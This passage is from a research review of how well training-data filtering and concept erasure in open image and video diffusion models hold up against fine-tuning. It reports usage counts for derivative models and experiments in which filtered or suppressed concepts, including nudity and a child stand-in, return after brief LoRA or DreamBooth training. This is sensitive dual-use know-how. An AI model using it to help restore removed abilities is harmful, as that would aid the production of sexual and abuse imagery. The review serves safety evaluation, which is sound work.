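Waifu Diffusion shows that amateurs could retrain version 2 extensively within weeks, but nobody seems to have measured how well the retrained models drew nudity. Anime is also an easier target than photographs, because simplified anatomy can satisfy viewers of a drawing, but people who want a photorealistic nude will notice errors in the body.

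Most hobbyists simply kept using version 1.5, released in October 2022, a month before 2.0. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory attributed this to dissatisfaction with the later, more heavily filtered versions, and called 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Nearly a year later, a Partnership on AI case study on abuse imagery (2024) found that 1.5 "remains the most popular base model" among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children.

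That finding partly supports the filter. Offenders kept using the old model for two years while a newer one was available for free, so the newer one can't have suited them much better. The finding also shows how little a filter can do when people still have copies of the developer's earlier model.

### The Civitai counts

Kamachee and colleagues quantified the difference in a study first published in December 2025 and later revised. They searched Civitai and counted the models marked NSFW for each generation of Stable Diffusion. They also reported the ratio of NSFW derivatives to other derivatives, which readers can use to calculate the NSFW share for each generation and estimate the total number of derivatives.

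| Base model | NSFW derivatives | Ratio of NSFW to other | NSFW share | All derivatives (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | 33% | 113,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | 17% | 1,100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 41% | 47,000 |

Version 1 has 199 times as many NSFW derivatives as version 2, but it also has about 100 times as many derivatives overall. The filter therefore does not explain the whole NSFW gap, since hobbyists also avoided version 2 for subjects like castles and spaceships. NSFW models make up 33% of version 1's derivatives and 17% of version 2's, so the share is about twice as high for version 1.

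Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai's pictures for three words associated with nudity. They got at least 179,345 hits for version 1 and its derivatives and 128 for version 2, a ratio of about 1,400. The true ratio is probably higher, because the site stops counting at 100,000 results for a single search. But people make more pictures of every sort with a popular model, so this ratio reflects popularity even more strongly than the count of derivatives does.

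Version 2's unpopularity had more than one possible cause, because Stability AI replaced the text encoder at the same time as it filtered the data. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, called 2.0 "a very different model" on which many old prompting tricks had stopped working. Adding the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski no longer produced high-quality fantasy art. Stability AI attributed the loss of artists' styles and celebrities to the new encoder and only the loss of NSFW content to filtering (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*), though many users assumed that it had deleted artists from the data. Users who lost a favourite style therefore had a reason to go back to version 1 that was unrelated to nudity.

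The new encoder also made version 2 incompatible with what hobbyists had already made for version 1. It represents each piece of a prompt with a longer list of numbers than the old encoder did, so the parts of the denoising network that read the prompt had to change shape. LoRAs trained for version 1 therefore didn't fit version 2, and nobody could merge in version 1 derivatives made for sexual images. Anyone who wanted version 2 to generate such images had to train it to do so, and most people had no reason to, since version 1.5 already could.

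The poor pictures of people are a more complicated matter, because the filter caused them. If hobbyists left version 2 because it drew bodies badly, then the filter did drive them away, though partly by making the model worse for everyone. The Reddit posts that Kamachee and colleagues quote suggest that the filter did drive users away. One says that users abandoned version 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". So it would be wrong to dismiss the whole factor of 100 as noise. The filter probably caused some of it, but we can't tell how much from the counts alone.

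Like version 2, Stable Diffusion XL changed the text encoding and had to compete with version 1.5, which was by then better established. Hobbyists nevertheless made some 47,000 derivatives of it, with a higher NSFW share than version 1's. An unfamiliar encoder and an established competitor are therefore evidently not enough to stop hobbyists from adopting a model that makes better pictures, although XL's change was gentler because it kept OpenAI's older encoder alongside a new one. XL is not a second test of filtering, because Stability AI published no threshold for it comparable to the ones for version 2. Its popularity for sexual images could mean that hobbyists overcame a strict filter on a large scale, or only that its data was lightly filtered.

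The fall in version 2's NSFW share, from a third to a sixth, is weaker evidence for a specific effect of the filter than it looks. The share would have dropped in much the same way even if fine-tuning nudity back into version 2 had been quite easy. People who wanted sexual images would still have left first, since version 1.5 needed no fine-tuning, and those who stayed would have wanted other images, such as landscapes.

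Kamachee and colleagues accept in their revised paper that architecture and community preferences may have contributed. Their claim that filtering made version 2 less useful for sexual images seems right about the model as released and the people who chose not to use it. But low adoption is very weak evidence of how recoverable the ability was, and the 186 NSFW derivatives show that some people at least tried to recover it. A laboratory can test recoverability much more directly by fine-tuning a filtered model and looking at what it produces.

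### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Stability AI also filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. Its researchers said in a March 2024 paper that they had used NSFW detectors to remove sexually explicit images, but unlike with version 2, they gave no threshold. The company released the weights of the Medium version on 12 June 2024.

Within hours of the Medium model's release, users were posting pictures of people lying on grass with limbs that bent the wrong way or merged into the ground. Many blamed the filter, arguing that a model that has seen few naked bodies never properly learns how bodies fit together. Stability AI's admission about false positives in version 2.0 makes this explanation plausible, but it is unproven. The model's small size, only 2 billion parameters, may also have contributed. Stability AI later acknowledged that the release had fallen short of expectations but did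 not confirm that filtering was the cause. A fair test would compare two versions of the model that differed only in whether their training data was filtered.

The licence is a second reason that few people built on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The original terms required payment for commercial use, and hobbyists weren't sure what they meant for derivatives. Civitai temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3 while it sought legal advice. Stability AI relaxed the terms in July 2024, but FLUX.1, a stronger model, came out on 1 August. Hobbyists had therefore had seven weeks with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium before a newer model replaced it, and for much of that time they had reason to worry about whether they could share what they made. Given this, a low count of sexual derivatives would be almost no evidence of the filter's effect.

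### Wan 2.1, a filtered model that hobbyists did adopt

The Chinese company Alibaba released Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model, in February 2025. Its technical report mentions sexual content in only one sentence, quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, which says that the developers "filter inappropriate content based on computed NSFW scores in all training data". As described, this is the same safeguard as in Stable Diffusion 2.

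Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open video models by counting search results on Civitai, an archive of Civitai's models, and Reddit. Wan 2.1 and later versions accounted for 62% of the NSFW model results on Civitai and the archive, and 41% of the other model results. On the Reddit forums they searched, Wan accounted for 40% of the NSFW results and 16% of the others. Only Stable Video Diffusion, Stability AI's video model, had a larger share of the NSFW results on those forums, at 46%.

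These numbers are rough. On Reddit, the NSFW share of LTX-Video, another of the ten, was only 0.04 times its share of everything else, which makes it appear almost useless for sexual content. Among models on Civitai the ratio was 2.33, which makes it appear unusually good for it. Some of the search terms are also ordinary words, such as "Mochi", which is both a video model and a Japanese rice cake, so a few of its results may be unrelated to video generation.

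More importantly, Wan is popular for all kinds of video. Among the Civitai videos that the search could attribute to one of these models, Wan accounted for 94% of the NSFW ones and 91% of the rest. By that measure, hobbyists prefer it for sexual videos only slightly more than for others. They seem to have chosen the best open video model available and used it for what they wanted, including sexual content.

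Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Alibaba's filtering "appears not to have been a strong safeguard". The filter may have been weak, leaving Wan able to generate sexual content from the start. Or it may have worked reasonably well and hobbyists trained the ability back in, since Civitai hosts thousands of LoRAs that make video models better at NSFW content. The two explanations have different implications for data filtering, and telling them apart would require testing the unmodified Wan 2.1. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and received no reply.

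If hobbyists did restore the ability to Wan, the available alternatives could explain the contrast with Stable Diffusion 2. Image hobbyists in 2022 already had an unfiltered model about as good as Stable Diffusion 2, so restoring what the filter had removed wasn't worth the effort. It was worthwhile for video hobbyists in 2025 because they had no unfiltered open model as good as Wan. On this account, people's interest in undoing a filter depends largely on how good the filtered model is compared with the alternatives, so a developer who improves a model also gives people more reason to undo its safeguards.

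### Timeline

Nobody has documented when a derivative of Stable Diffusion 2 first drew nudity well, so there is no way to calculate how long the filter remained effective. The Civitai figures are totals from a single period, without upload dates. The closest thing to a measurement of speed is the 28 days between version 2.1 and the comment about Waifu Diffusion 1.4, which is an upper limit on how long one group took to publish a large fine-tune of any kind.

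| Date | Event | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion 1, trained partly on adult material | None needed, since the model already had the ability |
| 24 November 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 follows, with a filter threshold of 0.1 | Missing: no dated derivative that demonstrably restores nudity |
| 7 December 2022 | Version 2.1 raises the threshold to 0.98 | Thirteen days for Stability AI to improve pictures of people |
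| December 2022 | Unstable Diffusion raises $56,177, and Kickstarter suspends the campaign | Missing: no date for a finished model that restores the ability |
| By 4 January 2023 | Waifu Diffusion 1.4, a fine-tune of version 2.1, is public | At most 28 days, but no test of what it could draw |
| By 16 February 2023 | The first beta of Waifu Diffusion 1.5 is public | At most 71 days after version 2.1, with no data size and no test for nudity |
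| 26 July 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL reaches version 1.0 | Missing: 19,015 NSFW derivatives by the time of the count, without upload dates |
| 12 June 2024 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Missing: the licence dispute and FLUX.1 interrupted work on derivatives |
| February 2025 | Alibaba releases Wan 2.1 | Missing: heavy NSFW use within the year, but no test of the original model and no date for the first sexual derivative |

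## Experiments on filtered training data: can fine-tuning teach the missing concept?

The counts of Stable Diffusion 2's derivatives don't show whether fine-tuning could have taught the model what the filter removed. Creţu and colleagues ran the most thorough laboratory test of that question. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a filter had removed pictures of children from the data, then fine-tuned the filtered ones. Filtering made the missing concept harder to produce, but about 15 minutes of fine-tuning undid most of the effect.

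### What automatic filters miss

Creţu and colleagues trained models of the Stable Diffusion 1 design on two public collections of captioned web images. CC3M has 2.3 million images of varied subjects, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million in which a program had detected a human face. Because the filtering depended on detecting children accurately, the team first compared more than 20 detection methods on hand-labelled samples. Some methods searched the captions for words like "toddler" or had a language model judge them. Others estimated ages from faces or asked a model that can interpret images whether a child was present.

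No detector found every image of a child. The best one on CC3M combined a picture-reading model with a long word list and caught 93.9% of the images of children, but it also flagged 35% of the images without children. The best one on LAION-Face caught 92.4%. Running it on the whole collection would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and $23,400, so the team used a detector that caught 87.3% and took nine days on eight data-centre graphics processors.

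The team estimates that at least 9,800 child images stayed in the filtered CC3M and about 519,000 in the filtered LAION-Face. In a collection of two billion pictures, the scale of Stable Diffusion's training data, even a detector that caught 94% of child images would miss millions. The filter also removed 27% of CC3M, although only about 7% of the pictures in CC3M show a child, so roughly three in four of the discarded pictures had no child in them.

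How much the leftover images matter depends on how many examples a model needs. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) compared how well three versions of Stable Diffusion imitated hundreds of famous people and art styles with how often each one appeared in the training data. Imitation improved sharply somewhere between 200 and 600 images. This threshold doesn't apply exactly to "child", a much broader concept than one face or style, but the leftover images in both filtered collections exceed it many times over. It is therefore not very surprising that later studies, cited by Creţu and colleagues, still got sexually explicit pictures out of Stable Diffusion 2.

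Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold directly in *Position* by training small models on 4,000 portraits of people with blond hair and no glasses, plus a varying number of people with glasses and another hair colour. No training picture showed both blond hair and glasses. With 750 glasses pictures, the model combined the two in about 0.1% of its outputs, and with 1,000 it did so in 1.5%. These results seem encouraging for developers whose filters are decent but imperfect.

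But Kale and colleagues then repeated the experiment with black hair and steered the generation more deliberately. This time the success rate was about 9% with 64 glasses pictures and 27% with 250. A threshold measured with ordinary requests can therefore make a filter look much safer than it is. Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning may work, "though the bar is high", and they leave open how the threshold changes in larger models.

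### What fine-tuning restored

The main test used the team's harmless stand-in for abuse material, a child wearing glasses. The filter removed pictures of children from the training data and kept pictures of glasses, much as a real filter might remove children and keep adult sexual content. The team recruited 1,135 people online, and each person rated 12 pictures on a seven-point scale for how confident they were that the picture showed a child with glasses. A rating counted as a success if the person was at least slightly confident.

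The table shows the measure from the security game, which is the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. It also compares the filtered and unfiltered models on raters' confidence and on the apparent age of the person in the successful pictures, after adjusting for style and image quality.

| Measure | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Tries needed, filtered model | 12 | 9 |
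| Tries needed, filtered model with an automated prompt search | 9 | 7 |
| Tries needed, filtered model after fine-tuning | 1 more than unfiltered | same as unfiltered |
| Raters' confidence after filtering | 2.4 points lower | 2.1 points lower |
| Raters' confidence after filtering and fine-tuning | 0.9 points lower | 0.4 points lower |
| Apparent age after filtering | 7.9 years older | 7.3 years older |
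| Apparent age after filtering and fine-tuning | 2.6 years older | 3.3 years older |

Before any fine-tuning, the filter had a modest effect. The filtered CC3M model needed 12 tries, which means it still succeeded between 22% and 24% of the time. The people in its successful pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered model, so the filter did more to remove young children than the number of tries suggests.

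Creţu and colleagues see the drop from 12 tries to 9 as confirmation that filtering is less effective on larger datasets. They may be right, but the LAION-Face filter also missed 13% of the child images, about twice the share that the CC3M filter missed. The missed images made up about 2% of the filtered LAION-Face dataset, compared with 0.6% for CC3M. The drop could therefore be due to the larger dataset, the weaker filter, or both.

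The team then trained a LoRA for each filtered model on 1,000 of the child images that the filter had removed, without selecting for glasses. Training took 16 minutes on one graphics card. Those images were less than 1% of the child images removed from CC3M and about 0.03% of those removed from LAION-Face. Even so, the number of tries needed fell to almost exactly that of the unfiltered models.

The restoration was incomplete, since people in the pictures still looked about three years older and raters were still a little less confident. The number of tries is too coarse a measure to show this, because a model that succeeds 64% of the time and one that succeeds 77% of the time both need three. The comparison also used unfiltered models that had no extra training. Fine-tuning them on the same 1,000 images might have improved them too and widened the gap.

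Filtering had no detectable effect on personalisation. Creţu and colleagues used DreamBooth to teach their models the faces of three child actors who became famous after the training data was compiled. Whether or not that data had been filtered, raters were about equally confident that the pictures showed the right child and that the child was wearing glasses. This makes sense, because the fine-tuning photographs supply the face that the filter left out. The evidence is thinner than for the other results, though. The team thought it would be unethical to show strangers pictures of identifiable children, so five internal raters judged just 120 pictures.

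### A concept the model had never seen

The leftover child images may have given fine-tuning a head start in these experiments. To rule this out, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a Pokémon that was absent from Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data and that the model could not generate. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, one team member counted 87 outputs out of 100 that showed it wearing glasses.

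Fine-tuning can work with so few pictures because the model has already learned the parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on many pictures of cats, green things, cartoons and glasses. It only had to learn which of these belong together under the new name, and it could then add the glasses as it would to any other subject.

The team checked whether the name itself had helped, since "gatito" is Spanish for "kitten". They scrambled its letters into a meaningless string and fine-tuned again. The model learned to draw the creature and could place it in a forest, but it couldn't reliably give it glasses. With a little more training, in which the team also fine-tuned the text encoder, the success rate rose to 85 in 100. The model had had trouble connecting an unfamiliar word to things it could already draw.

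If this explanation is right, fine-tuning should be harder when the model also lacks some of the parts. A cartoon cat is an easy case because no parts are missing. A model trained without images of naked bodies has still learned about skin, limbs and poses, but fine-tuning would have to teach it some anatomy as well as a new link.

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, tested something closer to this harder case. They trained an image model from scratch on 9.1 million photographs, after filtering out paintings and drawings, and used a text encoder trained only on text. When they checked 10,000 of the remaining pictures by hand, 71 contained some kind of art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and none contained a painting. They then trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 paintings.

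In a study with 42 participants, the results were on a par with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 using the same kind of LoRA. The team estimates that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained on more than 191 million pictures containing art. Ren and colleagues also traced which training pictures had contributed most to particular outputs. For one picture in the style of Matisse and one in the style of Lichtenstein, the top-ranked training pictures were ordinary photographs. The model had apparently built much of each style from colours and shapes learned elsewhere, which fits the explanation for Sprigatito.

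The filter still left some users with worse results. StyleAligned, a rival technique that relies on the art in a model's original training data, worked far better on Stable Diffusion 1.4 than on the photographs-only model. Participants chose the photographs-only model with its LoRA over StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 only 31.5% of the time. So a few dozen pictures were enough to teach a missing style at respectable quality, but the best results still came from a model originally trained on art.

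### What harmless fine-tuning does to a filtered model

Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to restore what was removed. Felix Friedrich, a researcher at Black Forest Labs, and colleagues at German universities and institutes tested whether a filter's benefit survives such fine-tuning in *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026). They trained several versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, each on about 8 million pictures, varying the share of unsafe pictures from 0% to 9.6%. The unsafe pictures covered nine categories, including nudity, violence and weapons. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them designed to draw out unsafe pictures.

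The model trained on no unsafe pictures produced unsafe outputs 16.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the model trained on the most. Sexual content and nudity depended most on the training data. Even when Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four detectors had flagged, the rate fell only to 13.6%. They attribute most of the remaining unsafe outputs to composition, in which the model combines harmless elements into unsafe scenes.

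They then fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four detectors had rated as safe. The rate of unsafe outputs rose in every case.

| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe outputs before | Unsafe outputs after | Filtered model's advantage before | Filtered model's advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (filtered) | 16.6% | 25.3% | – | – |
| 1.2% (the collection as found) | 20.6% | 26.6% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
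| 9.6% (unsafe pictures added) | 26.4% | 32.2% | 9.8 points | 6.9 points |

Friedrich and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the 9.6% model, in which the filtered model kept about 70% of its advantage. The 1.2% model is closer to what a developer would have released without a filter, and the filtered model kept only about a third of its advantage over that model. The remaining advantage of 1.3 points is not much larger than the sampling error. On this evidence, a modest amount of harmless fine-tuning can undo most of what a realistic filter achieved.

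The filtered model had no suppressed ability to uncover, so this isn't resurgence. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that training on attractive pictures makes a model generally more capable and realistic, which also makes it better at unsafe scenes. That would explain why the unfiltered models became less safe too. The rates combine all nine categories, so the rate for nudity alone might be different. The filtered model could also draw some unsafe things before fine-tuning. A model that lacked a concept as completely as Stable Diffusion 1.4 lacked Sprigatito would presumably not learn it from unrelated pictures.

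### Side effects on related concepts

A filter that removes children also removes much of what appears alongside them. Creţu and colleagues tested three related concepts by generating 50 pictures of a mother, a woman and a playground with each model.

Generated mothers looked 12.5 years older after CC3M was filtered and 8.8 years older after LAION-Face was filtered, presumably because photographs of young mothers often include their children. On LAION-Face, mothers and women were also more likely to appear in paintings or other stylised pictures. The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at generating playgrounds, probably because every LAION-Face picture contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children. The CC3M model was not significantly affected, since CC3M has many pictures without people and enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained after filtering.

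To avoid these side effects, the team tried a detector that raises fewer false alarms. This fixed two of the problems on LAION-Face: mothers no longer looked significantly older, and women no longer came out more stylised. But on CC3M it created new ones, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. Some of the damage comes from removing the children themselves, which a more precise detector can't prevent.

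Standard quality scores mostly did not reflect this. Creţu and colleagues used a common measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, and it changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons. Friedrich and colleagues report that safety filtering did not measurably reduce quality, but they relied on overall scores of the same general kind. Their filter also removed only about 1% of the pictures, while the child filter removed more than a quarter. Filtering may well do little harm to a model when the unwanted material is rare and separate from everything else. Pictures of children are neither rare nor separate, and nudity probably falls somewhere in between, given how many ordinary pictures of people Stability AI's first filter removed.

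### Does filtering still raise the barrier?

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models". Kamachee and colleagues cite the same experiments and accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to make sexual images. But they argue that filtering "substantially increases barriers to misuse", because someone has to do the fine-tuning first.

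The experiments are consistent with both views, partly because the models were small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues trained each of theirs for about five days on four graphics processors, to make pictures only 256 pixels wide. They expect larger models to be even easier to restore, since these generalise better, but they didn't test this. Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their model, to 3.6 billion parameters, and the filter's effect barely changed. They did not report fine-tuning the larger version, which is still far smaller than the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1.

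Glasses are also simpler to add to an image than sexual content, which involves whole bodies and poses. If sexual content is harder for models to compose, the experiments overstate how easily fine-tuning restores it.

The most important gap in these experiments is that nobody measured how much longer it takes to get from a recognisable picture to one that people would choose over the output of an unfiltered model. Raters only had to recognise a child with glasses, so a picture could pass while looking terrible. Kamachee and colleagues have this quality barrier in mind, and overcoming it could take 16 minutes or several weeks of work by someone skilled. An experiment could measure the difference by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model until both reach the same quality target. The art experiment comes closest to this, and the extra effort there was small for one technique and considerable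 for another.

Creţu and colleagues have committed offenders in mind, while Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make non-consensual images are teenagers with little technical skill, whom a small obstacle might stop. They compare this to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find it.

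Both teams agree that a filtered model is harder to misuse as released, and that fine-tuning can restore what the filter removed. Kamachee and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects resistance to harmful fine-tuning in diffusion models. Saying that filtering gives "no protection" slightly overstates the results, because differences in age and confidence remain, but it is nearly true when someone is willing to spend 16 minutes fine-tuning the model.

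The unskilled teenager would not need to do any fine-tuning if they could find and download somebody else's restored version. The piracy comparison is about finding that version, since the search engines made files harder to find but no harder to produce. The comparison is a good argument for keeping restored models off hosting sites, but a weaker one for filtering the training data.

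## Experiments on suppressed concepts: return after unrelated fine-tuning

A suppressed model has already learned the concept it no longer shows, so later training might bring the concept back without including any examples of it. Several teams have tested this by suppressing a concept, fine-tuning the model on something harmless, and then prompting the model for the concept again. The concept came back almost completely with some suppression methods and hardly at all with others, although some of those others had not suppressed it much to begin with.

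### How suppression is trained

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues, relies on a quirk of how these models follow prompts. At each round of denoising, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once for the user's prompt and once for an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's own effect, which the program then exaggerates:

guided prediction = ε(∅) + ω [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

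Here ∅ is the empty prompt, c is the user's prompt, and ω is a number above 1 that sets how strongly the picture follows c.

To suppress a concept, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains a second copy to push the other way. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, give the objective for newer models. For a model that predicts noise, training makes this error as small as possible:

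error = ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − target‖²

target = ε_θ*(z_t, t, ∅) − η [ε_θ*(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ*(z_t, t, ∅)]

- ε_θ(z_t, t, c) is what the copy in training predicts for the forbidden concept c, given the noisy latent z_t at noise level t.
- ε_θ*(z_t, t, ∅) is what the frozen copy predicts for an empty prompt.
- The square brackets contain the concept's own effect in the frozen copy.
- η sets how far the new prediction should move in the opposite direction.

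Suppose that for one number in the latent, the frozen copy predicts 0.30 with an empty prompt and 0.50 with the prompt "gun". The concept's effect is 0.20, so with η = 1 the target is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If ω is 3.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.30 + 3.5 × 0.20 = 1.00. If the suppressed model's prediction for an empty prompt hasn't changed, its guided prediction is 0.30 + 3.5 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.40, so the prompt "gun" now steers the picture away from guns.

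The developer doesn't need to collect any pictures of guns for this, because the model makes the noisy latents itself from the concept's prompt.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces the gradual training with a formula that changes only the weights in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoising network. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) describes the edit as making the network treat the forbidden words like a more general term. For example, a celebrity's name might come to mean "a person". Other methods combine the two approaches. MACE, for instance, makes a similar direct edit, but to the words around the forbidden one, and then trains a LoRA to complete the removal.

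### Gone, or only harder to reach

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways suppression might work. It might misdirect the model's guidance, so the model can still draw a gun but the word "gun" no longer makes it do so. Or it might make the model less likely to draw a gun whatever the prompt, perhaps to the point where it cannot. They tested suppressed models by means other than the prompt, such as giving the model part of a picture to complete, and concluded that resistance to hostile prompts is not enough to show that a concept is gone.

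The ESD formula fits the first account better because it directly constrains only the model's predictions for the forbidden prompt. But every prompt uses the same weights, so the training may also weaken the concept for other prompts.

To test how easily a model relearns suppressed concepts, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, suppressed ten everyday objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, including a church, a chain saw and a French horn, and then deliberately trained them back in. An image classifier recognised the right object in 75% of the original model's pictures. Suppression with ESD lowered this to 0.5%, and DreamBooth training on pictures of each object raised it to 47%. With UCE, the rate was 11% after suppression and 58% after the same DreamBooth training. A second retraining technique, which reversed the ESD objective, restored ESD-suppressed objects to 77%, slightly above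 the original 75%, but UCE-suppressed objects to only 49%.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts had been dormant in the weights. Their experiment shows that suppression doesn't stop someone who wants a concept back. They timed restorations of the cassette player, which the original model drew recognisably only 7% of the time, and each took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. The experiment is weaker evidence of dormancy, because fine-tuning also taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw Sprigatito, which was not in its training data. A concept that comes back after training on its own pictures might therefore have been learned again.

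Training on unrelated pictures is a better test of whether a suppressed ability is dormant. If the new pictures don't contain the concept and the model starts drawing it, the ability must have come largely from what was already in the weights.

### Erased celebrities return

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran this test with seven suppression methods. In the main experiment, they suppressed 100 celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned it on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. They used a face-recognition program to measure how often requests for the suppressed celebrities produced the right face. They ran similar experiments on cars, ships and birds, and on a mixed category of hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, each time fine-tuning on harmless pictures from the same general area.

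| Suppression method | Celebrities, before and after | Objects, before and after | Hate, violence and self-harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
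| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The first five methods retrain the model gradually, and all of them lost much of whatever suppression they had achieved. SDD has no entry in the last column because it left the model unable to produce any pictures properly. The celebrity results are the most persuasive because a model can't work out one actor's face from pictures of ten other people, so it must have kept the face.

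The direct edit in UCE held up far better. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that this is because it cuts the link between a name and a face at the point where the network processes the name. If so, UCE should work best on concepts that depend on a single word. Violence is not such a concept, and UCE's results on it were stable mainly because the edit had suppressed so little to begin with. Each test prompt had originally produced an inappropriate picture at least 70% of the time, and after suppression the prompts still did so 65% of the time.

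This experiment somewhat favoured resurgence because the new pictures resembled the forgotten ones. The new pictures were also generated. If they came from the original Stable Diffusion, training on them would have moved the suppressed model back towards the original, which training on a hobbyist's own photographs might not do.

After fine-tuning, some models produced a suppressed object when asked for something else, such as a car when the prompt was for an aeroplane. This finding is smaller but more worrying for ordinary users. Four of the seven methods, including UCE, had this problem in at least one object test.

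### Why unrelated training can undo suppression

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain why suppressed concepts return using a highly simplified diffusion model that is linear and takes no prompts. In this model, a concept corresponds to certain directions in the space of possible weight changes, and perfect suppression sets the weights to zero along those directions. Later training pushes the weights in directions that depend on the new pictures. If these directions are at exact right angles to the concept's, the concept stays suppressed. At 80 degrees, about 17% of the push acts along the concept's direction. Exact right angles are unlikely when the space has very many dimensions.

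They also derive a minimum for how far the weights move back along the concept's directions:

change ≥ 2 √(1 − α) √γ / (αλ + 1 − α)

Here α is the share of picture, as opposed to noise, in the noisy latent. γ is the overlap between the two sets of directions, about 0.03 in the 80-degree example, and λ measures how much the new pictures vary along the concept's directions. With α = 0.9 and λ = 1, the minimum change is about 0.11. If the new pictures hardly vary along those directions, so that λ = 0.01, the minimum change is about 1.0, nine times as much. Roughly speaking, such pictures constrain the weights only weakly, so a slight push changes them a lot.

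The proof explains how unrelated training could revive a concept in principle. It implies that any overlap will bring back some of the concept, but the amount may be tiny, as the results for UCE suggest. It also can't show which real method will fail, because real image models are nonlinear and take prompts.

Similarity seems to matter in practice too. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study, *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025), in which someone who knows which concept a developer suppressed can revive it by choosing training pictures that look harmless but resemble it. This case falls between relearning and resurgence, because the pictures don't show the concept but the person chooses them to bring it back.

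### Cartoon monsters and nudity

Nudity is the concept that matters most for real releases. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, suppressed it in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on one of three sets of cartoons. The first showed Pokémon and no people, the second showed characters from the series *Naruto*, and the third consisted of anime drawings by hobbyists. Some of the hobbyists' drawings were suggestive, but the team checked that none showed exposed body parts. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which NudeNet found exposed body parts when prompts asked for nudity or hinted at it.

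| Suppression method | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After *Naruto* | After hobbyist anime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, as a LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, as a LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

Friedrich and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning made even filtered models produce more unsafe pictures, perhaps by making them more capable in general. A general gain in capability can't fully explain the results here, because it should also have made nudity more common in the original model, where it became slightly less common (first row). The increase in the other rows therefore has something to do with the suppression.

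How much suppression survived depended on the fine-tuning images. Before fine-tuning, the first ESD model was 45 points below the original. After training on Pokémon it was 29 points below, about two-thirds of the initial gap, and after training on the hobbyist anime it was 12.5 points below, a little over a quarter.

Kim and colleagues also looked at pictures from different stages of fine-tuning and found that nudity reappeared before the model had picked up the cartoon style. They suggest that the weights first slip back towards their original state and only then adapt to the new pictures. To test this, they worked with models in which both the suppression and the later training were LoRAs, so that the final weights were a sum:

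W = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_new

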